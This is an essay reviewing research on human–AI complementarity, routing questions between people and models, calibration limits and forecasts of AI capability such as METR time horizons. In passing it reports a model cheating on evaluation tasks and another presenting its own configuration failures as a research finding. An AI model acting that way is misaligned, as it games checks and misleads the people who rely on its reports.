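People can also misjudge how good the AI is, and so check its work too much or too little. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse what happens to a worker's total output when this occurs. Their worker spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up each project. The AI attempts it and succeeds with probability *m*, and the worker then spends a time *t* reviewing the result. Review repairs a failed project with probability 1 − e⁻ᵗ. In *C* hours the worker therefore completes

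[1 − (1 − *m*)e⁻ᵗ] × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀)

successful projects. More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them. The worker chooses the amount of review that would be best if their belief about *m* were correct.

Suppose that set-up takes an hour and the worker has 100 hours. An hour of review then repairs 63% of failures.

| AI's actual success rate | Worker's belief | Review per project | Successful projects |
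|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 69 minutes | 31.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 59 minutes | 33.4 |
| 10% | 28% | 39 minutes | 32.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 49 minutes | 35.6 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 20.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 59 minutes | 35.3 |

A worker who judges both AIs correctly gains from the better one. A worker who overestimates both gains slightly from the first AI but stops reviewing when the second arrives. Output then falls from 32.1 projects to 20.0, well below what the worker completed without AI. Underestimating the better AI barely reduces output in this example, since the extra review catches some additional failures.

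The loss is temporary if the AI keeps improving. A worker who reviews nothing attempts 100 projects, so output passes the unaided level once the AI succeeds about 32% of the time. But the firm may do badly for several releases before then, and it also pays for the AI on every failed project.

Some evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and did worse. Workers who overestimate the AI may not learn otherwise from experience, because once they stop reviewing its work they no longer see most of its errors. Qi and Wang add that some employers reward staff for using AI more, which is the wrong incentive for those who already overestimate it.

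Their paper is theoretical, and it assumes that every project is equally hard and that the worker can repair the AI's failures as easily as any others. But mistakes in fluent output are often harder to find. Review would then be worth less, and careful workers would gain less from the AI than the table suggests.

### When the weaker party can still help

A person who is less accurate than an AI on average can still improve its results if the two make different errors and someone can tell which to believe in a given case. A reviewer raises the AI's accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they overrule right ones. The physicians using CORA made different errors from it, since they were right in 48 of the 92 cases where it was wrong. But they could not tell those cases from the ones where they should have deferred to it.

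Sometimes a fixed rule can replace this judgment. Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, that two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are all unrelated. A majority vote of the three is right 92.8% of the time, even though nobody knows in advance when the AI will be wrong. If the doctors were each right only 70% of the time, the vote would be right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The vote beats the AI only if the doctors are each right more than 75% of the time. And if both doctors missed everything the AI missed, the vote could never correct it.

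Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. No single person in a combined group has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, as a doctor using a chatbot does. But a combined group takes several people's time, which a hospital may not have for every patient.

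Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what someone can safely do without knowing how good the AI is. They prove that if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, a cautious adjustment towards the AI's prediction is certain to improve on the person's own prediction, as long as the AI's prediction has a known minimum connection with the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, as they did in the forecasting data examined in the paper, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough or the person poor enough. The proof compares the person with and without the AI, so it guarantees augmentation but not complementarity.

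Knowing when to overrule a better machine is still the hardest part. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, once the right answers are known, and a doctor who already knew the right answer would not need the AI. A hospital can, however, record how often its doctors' past corrections were right, and for which kinds of case. That record is evidence of whether the next correction will be right, though it becomes weaker evidence whenever the model or the doctors change.

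Ferrario and colleagues also object that under complementarity any gain counts as a success, however small or expensive. Average accuracy can also understate what a person adds. If, in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer wrongly overrides the AI on ten minor ones but stops one fatal overdose, the team is less accurate than the AI, but the hospital should still keep the reviewer.

If the person and the machine each do a different part of the task, nobody has to choose between two complete answers. In their 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better relative to both the person alone and the better of the two. They call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. It is still the most encouraging result for designers, but to apply it they must know beforehand which parts the person does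 better.

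## Whether a list can decide who should answer

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to directly testing a capability list. The researchers had a language model use a written list to send each of several thousand questions to a person or to an AI. They took the list's entries from a smaller study that an overlapping group had published that May.

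### Where people were right and the AI was wrong

The May study compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people hired online. The questions covered facts, long texts, reasoning, science and detecting deceptive AI assistants. Three people answered each question, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 85 questions (8.9%).

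The best of several methods for routing questions by confidence scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. That is about four questions, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

They then looked for common features in the questions that only people had got right. All 12 factual ones, such as a question about the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, needed just one web search. The AI did better at questions that required chaining several facts together. When judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, people tended to notice social manipulation and signs of fraud familiar from daily life, while the AI tended to notice technical threats and departures from instructions in routine work. But anyone who searches a dozen questions for a common feature is likely to find one, so these patterns needed a test on new questions.

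### What a perfect router could gain

Shi and colleagues collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions in eight collections, again with three people per question. For each question, they compared the most common human answer with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The results for Sonnet follow.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
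| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An oracle router is a hypothetical router that picks a correct answer whenever the people or the AI has one. It would score 78.0%, which is the 65.3% that Sonnet got right plus the 12.7% that only people got right.

A real router can affect the score only on the 28.2% of questions that exactly one side got right. If it chose at random on those, it would recover half of the 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong and lose half of the 15.5% that Sonnet got right, finishing 1.4 points below Sonnet alone. A router that is equally good at recognising both kinds of question must choose correctly on more than 55% of them (15.5/28.2) to beat Sonnet, and on about 73% to beat it by 5 points.

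The oracle figure exaggerates what is achievable because it includes lucky guesses, which no real router could identify in advance. About half of the questions offered only two answers. On a test made up entirely of such questions, coin tosses would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, so an oracle router that combined Sonnet with a coin would score 82.7%.

The 12.7% figure also depends on which questions Shi and colleagues chose. They left out collections of questions on which a screening model scored 70% or more, since an AI that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. An office that uses AI for work it does well should expect fewer useful corrections. The people in the study were also not specialists, and a lawyer checking contracts might catch errors that they would miss.

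### The list as instructions

Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from May into ten entries and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini as instructions for choosing who should answer each question. The model was supposed to choose the AI unless the question clearly matched an entry in the human column.

| Send to the AI | Send to a person |
|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning that need technical knowledge | Facts about named people, places or works that a web search can find |
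| Finding a detail in a long text | Spotting social manipulation |
| Calculation and logic where the difficulty is finding an approach | Spotting familiar signs of fraud |
| Recalling obscure specialist facts | Carrying out a fixed procedure slowly and carefully, such as counting characters |
| Spotting suspicious actions in a long record of an agent's work | Judgments based on shared culture, such as what people find funny |

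The 1951 list by Fitts and his co-authors assigned routine procedures to machines, but one entry in these instructions assigns some of them to people because language models skip steps. Another entry assigns chains of facts to people if each fact is easy to look up, although the AI did better at such chains in the May results.

GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the AI's answers in this test. Averaged over the eight collections, the router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, and 1.2 points below when the instructions included eight worked examples. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, but both versions scored about 15 points below the oracle router. Because the collections differ greatly in size, counting every question equally widens the gap between the router and the AI alone to about 2 points.

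The next table shows the results without worked examples. The figures for people are calculated from the reported differences between the router and people and between the router and the AI.

| Type of question | Number | People minus AI, points | Router minus AI, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 1,212 | −7.5 | −6.9 |
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 511 | +4.1 | +0.6 |
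| Which of two replies a user preferred | 411 | +5.3 | +4.1 |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 371 | +11.6 | +4.6 |
| Searchable facts | 240 | −4.6 | −4.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | −7.6 | −1.3 |
| Whether an agent is acting suspiciously | 106 | −5.7 | +0.9 |
| When to treat groups of people differently | 58 | −31.0 | −6.9 |

The router did help with deceptive messages, and that gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Its largest loss was on cultural questions, where it scored almost the same as people. It had probably sent nearly all of these questions to people, although the AI was better at them.

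### Why the router recovered errors and created others

The router sent people 98% of the questions about searchable facts. It read only the question, so its choices can also be applied to Sonnet's answers. Of the 240 factual questions, only people were right on 24 and only Sonnet was right on 26. Sending all 240 to people would therefore correct 24 of Sonnet's errors but lose 26 of its right answers.

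The same thing happened across the whole test. Shi and colleagues compared the list with a router that used the consistency of Sonnet's and people's answers. The list recovered 191 human corrections that the router missed, while the router recovered 26 that the list missed. But the list also replaced more of Sonnet's right answers with wrong ones than the router did.

In May, the factual questions that only people got right were all easy to search for. This does not show that people do better on searchable questions in general, because the AI may get most of those right too. To justify the entry, a list-maker would have to compare people and the AI on all the searchable questions, including the ones the AI answered correctly.

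Even that comparison would hold only for a particular model. On cultural questions, people scored 71.0%, above Gemini's 67.0% but below Sonnet's 72.8%. Someone comparing people with Gemini alone would therefore list cultural knowledge as a human strength, but would list it as an AI strength after testing only Sonnet.

Testing people and the AI on each type of question, then assigning each type to whichever did better, would have worked better than the list. With GPT-5.4-mini, people would have answered the three types on which they did better, and the total score would have been about 2.7 points higher than the AI's alone. This calculation uses the test results to assign the types, so a designer who had to assign them beforehand would probably gain less.

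The entries were also hard to apply consistently. When Shi and colleagues added the worked examples, the router changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. In its explanations, it described the same puzzles as careful execution when it chose a person and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

A list fitted to one task and one AI can do better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) recorded how well people and an AI did on the same examples, and how often people relied on the AI. An algorithm found groups of similar examples where people had relied on the AI too little or too much, and a language model wrote a rule describing each group. Teaching people these rules improved their accuracy by 5.2% at spotting traffic lights in unclear images. But on multiple-choice questions the training had no effect, and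 showing people the rules' recommendations during the task made them less accurate.

### Why confidence did not solve the problem

A router can send people the questions on which the AI is unsure, whatever their type. The May results show why this achieved so little. They include GPT-5-mini's average confidence, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions.

| Who was right | Share of questions | AI's average confidence |
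|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only people | 8.9% | 65% |
| Neither | 22.2% | 52% |

The AI was least confident about questions that people could not answer either, so sending those to people gained nothing. Sending people most of the questions that only they could answer would also have meant sending them many that only the AI could answer. The router sent people only 9 of the 85 questions that they got right and the AI got wrong. Even the best cut-off, chosen with the answers known, would have raised the score only to 69.5%.

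Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question collection, confidence measure, adjustment, and pairing of people with a model. They picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which favours routing. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. When all the test questions were pooled, choosing whichever side was more consistent beat Sonnet alone, but by only 0.9 points out of a possible 12.

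Consistency is a poor guide to correctness when a model repeats the same mistake. One confidence measure was how often a model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question five times. On unsafe tasks for household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right. The router treated this agreement as certainty and kept Sonnet's answers.

Better calibration would not necessarily help. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general limit for yes-no questions. Any fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same party.

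An example with 40 yes-no questions shows how this can happen.

| Questions | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Right, 80% sure | Right, 60% sure |
| 3 | Wrong, 80% sure | Right, 60% sure |
| 12 | Right, 60% sure | Right, 80% sure |
| 3 | Right, 60% sure | Wrong, 80% sure |
| 10 | Wrong, 60% sure | Wrong, 60% sure |

The AI is 80% sure on 15 questions and gets 12 right, and it is 60% sure on the other 25 and gets 15 right, so its confidence is exactly calibrated. The person's confidence is too, and each gets 27 of the 40 questions right. A router that always follows the more confident of the two gets only 24 right, because in this example the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree.

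Peng and colleagues allow one exception. Following a calibrated party is always safe when it is completely certain, so one party could make all the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. Otherwise, the router needs records of how both did on the same cases, as in learning to defer. Shi and colleagues tried this with a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, training a router on 794 questions for which they knew whether the model and the people had been right. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people and got only 13 more right than people did alone. Having such records therefore does not guarantee a useful router, though a larger set might help.

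Confidence-based routing has worked on at least one realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7%, and the majority of the people on 80.6%. When people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least consistent, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the consistency cut-off was chosen from among those that worked best on these same sentences. On the 280 sentences, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% but people's fell only to 71.3%, so the AI's inconsistency identified sentences that people could judge better. In the May study, by contrast, people were right on only 35% of the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and the AI on 38%.

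### How AI assistance removed useful corrections

Routing also depends on people continuing to catch the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance that made people less likely to catch them. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without saying how confident it was. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

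| | No assistance | Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People's accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Share of all questions that only people got right | 12.7% | about 7.1% |
| Oracle router | 78.0% | about 72.4% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on questions that Sonnet got right. But those improvements don't help a router that can already take Sonnet's answer. Offering three answers did not prevent overreliance. In one collection, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who picked a listed answer picked the right one.

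Gemini's assistance had a similar effect, lowering people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. People were supposed to fill in the parts Gemini was unsure about, but on cultural questions Gemini left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions.

Some of the decline may have other causes. The models could search the web when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own, but not when they assisted people, so people may have seen worse suggestions. Shi and colleagues also could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random.

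People may correct more of an AI's mistakes when they see its evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on the sentences their AI was unsure about. People who saw its search results and selected quotations became more accurate when the AI was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes on the sentences it had got wrong.

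Routing combined with this evidence reached 91.3%, but some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, since many people had done the task before. In a later round, unassisted people had improved enough that routing reached 90.3% even when they saw no evidence. The evidence no longer made a clear difference in that round, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

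## How fast the boundary moves and whether the movement can be foreseen

The ten entries that Shi and colleagues tested came from results for an older model. The test can't show how much of the list's failure was due to its age, but for any capability list it matters how long the entries stay true. A designer who could foresee when machines will overtake people at a task could put an expiry date beside the entry.

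### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

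1. Skilled professionals do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.
2. The model, equipped with tools, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

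A two-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long human professionals take to do it. The model usually finishes several times faster. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so their two hours are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced employee's.

If *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* the human time, the curve is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* log₁₀ *t*.

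The left side is 0 at 50% success and about 1.39 at 80%, so the gap between the two horizons depends on *b*, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes *b* about 1.9.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because a longer task gives the model more chances to fail. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord in which METR's data fit a constant risk of failure in each minute of the task. On that assumption, a model that completes half of its two-hour tasks would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 84% of half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes and its 99% horizon under two minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 18% of its 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a constant risk. METR does not publish 99% horizons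 because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary threshold and that a graph based on it does not address reliability. This is a good objection to using the horizon to decide which tasks to hand over to machines. It matters less for measuring the speed of change, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. GPT-5's horizon is five times as long at 50% as at 80%, so if horizons grow tenfold a year, the 80% horizon lags by about nine months.

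### The figures for 2026

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

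The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier collection took people 16 hours or more. The same page says GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

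Some doublings of the time horizon also take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The figures are also a weak guide to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models did badly on some of METR's new tasks regardless of how long the tasks were. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue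 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When the trend itself bends

Even a steady trend is hard to extrapolate, because small errors in the rate compound quickly. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In a year, it would reach 16 hours at the old rate and 50 hours at the new one.

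*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a forecast, made that January. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within two months, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is close to the top of Cotra's range.

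The rate had shown signs of changing. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But a forecaster who has seen the rate change twice still has to guess whether it will change again.

### A verdict that depended on the time allowed

Whether people or machines do a task better can also depend on its length. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR now includes in its horizon measurements, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had 32. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes from the 2024 research that people gained more from extra time.

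A capability list written then would have needed two entries for AI research, one assigning work that takes an afternoon to machines and another assigning work that takes a week to people. Both entries are now out of date. Faisal reports a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra that includes tasks that take a person 32 hours, although completing half of such tasks is not the same as outscoring an expert who has 32 hours to improve a result.

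### Crashing waves or a rising tide

METR's steep curve implies that abilities arrive suddenly. On GPT-5's curve, the model has a 13% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the chance rises to 50% after one year and 87% after two, so someone who tested the task once and listed it as human work would soon be wrong.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, first released in April 2026, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT examined whether ordinary office work behaves this way. They took 6,648 tasks involving text from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could cut the time each task took by at least 10%. The researchers wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and had 5 of 41 language models answer each example. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from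 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

| Quality of answer | Share of answers reaching it |
|---|---|
| At least the minimum the job requires | 60.0% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The models' success hardly depended on how long a task took people. When a task took ten times as long, the share of acceptable answers fell by only about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. The slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's original data implies a drop of about 26 points. In roughly half of the occupational groups, longer tasks were not clearly harder for the models.

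Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Across all task lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide".

Their data also yield a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's. This doubling time and the rise in acceptable answers reflect the same progress. When success barely depends on task length, a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task at which the rate is 60%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say how large an improvement was without choosing a scale. For a manager deciding whether to hand over a report, 10 more acceptable answers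 in 100 is a more useful figure than the doubling time.

The two kinds of test probably give different results because their tasks differ. METR's agents have to find and fix their own mistakes over many steps, while the MIT models got all the information they needed in one prompt and wrote at most 700 words. A consultant may need a day for a market summary mostly because gathering the facts takes that long, and a prompt that supplies the facts removes much of that work. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that METR's programming tasks have more clearly defined answers.

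If the trend continues, they project that models will produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on length. They draw two conclusions for planning:

- Workers, firms and governments probably have several years to adapt, because AI is unlikely to go from poor to better than people on a whole group of tasks within a year.
- Workers can't protect themselves by moving to another kind of text-based task, because AI is improving at nearly all of them.

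Even in 2030, on this projection, between 3 and 12 answers in 100 would need someone to notice that they were unusable.

Mertens and colleagues describe the projection as an upper bound, since growth in computing may slow. But progress may have sped up since they collected their data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (with a margin from 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, almost the same months that the MIT data cover. In the MIT data, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At twice the speed, it would halve every 13 to 17 months. Progress on office tasks may not have sped up that much, however, because Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

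### Placing models on a human scale

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. A firm that used the overall score to choose between the two for writing software would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

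The index also cannot rank both people and models correctly on a single scale, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. An analysis from the end of August 2026 therefore splits the index into four scales and adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

| Scale | Where the best models stood in August 2026 | Projection |
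|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts | Level with experts in spring 2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | |
| Long tasks with tools | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run them on current models | |

The data behind this are thin, although it resembles the dated capability list a designer would want. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker had a score, and the statistical model gave consistent results only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best AI models were still below average adults on puzzles. The science tests mostly measure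 knowledge of facts from across a field, so a model that ranks high on them does not necessarily do research better than a scientist.

### One entry from 2025 to 2026

An entry on these lists can change quickly, as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show. Models scored under 5% in 2025, but by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, while people succeeded in 62% of their attempts. Margondai and colleagues report that the best verified commercial systems were still far below people at the end of 2025.

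Yet the July 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues still lists the puzzles as a human advantage, with a machine score of 4.9%. That score was correct for 2025 but had been out of date for at least five months. By then the average person no longer had an advantage. People as a group may still have had one, since essentially every puzzle had been solved by at least one person and Deep Think still missed about one in seven.

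Results on the test's successor changed even faster. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading system could master any of its games. GPT-6 Astra was available by October, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its score as 99.9%. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio points out that the software kept the model's reasoning between steps, and that OpenAI's chart compares this result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but anyone who listed "working out the rules of an unfamiliar game" as a human strength in March would have had to remove it within about half a year.

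### Professional work

Tests of professional work have produced less dramatic results. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and graders compared the models' work with professionals' work without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that in the first results, from 2025, the best model matched or outperformed the professional in just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 generation of models, so those results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

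The graders often disagreed with one another, and the choice of tasks affects the average. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their test covers fields such as chip design and biology and leaves out government and real estate.

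Epoch AI set a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the work from its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as planning a research project and designing a graphic. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

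The researchers removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 already usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### The average and the single task

Suppose a firm has 200 text-based tasks and a model does 120 of them acceptably. If the MIT trend applies, the model will do another 16 to 20 acceptably in a year. The firm can budget for retraining the people who do those tasks now, but the trend does not show which tasks they will be. A gradual rise in the average also does not mean that each task improves gradually. The average would rise by the same amount if the model went from always failing to always succeeding at 18 tasks and did the rest only as well as before. If most of the firm's tasks are alike, the model's performance on all of them may also change together.

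Knowing how long a task takes people helps only a little in predicting whether a model can do it. Among METR's tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A designer who knew only that a task took people two hours could not have predicted which of these groups it would fall into.

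Forecasts for a single ability can also be badly wrong even when average progress matches predictions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how hard a problem models can solve without first writing out their reasoning. The forecasters' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes.

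The boundary can move even without a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models suddenly became much better once people prompted them to work step by step. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Mertens and colleagues give one reason for the disagreement, that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a leap. A designer can reduce that problem by recording partial success. A task on which a model meets 95% of Epoch's requirements is probably closer to moving from people to machines than one on which it meets 40%, although the last few requirements may be the hardest.

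*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting tasks that agents have been found unable to do each time a new model comes out. The average trend can help an organisation decide how much retesting to pay for, and partial scores can help it decide which tasks to retest first. For a task that takes ten times as long as the model's horizon, the 13% chance of success today is a reason to leave it with a person and retest within the year.
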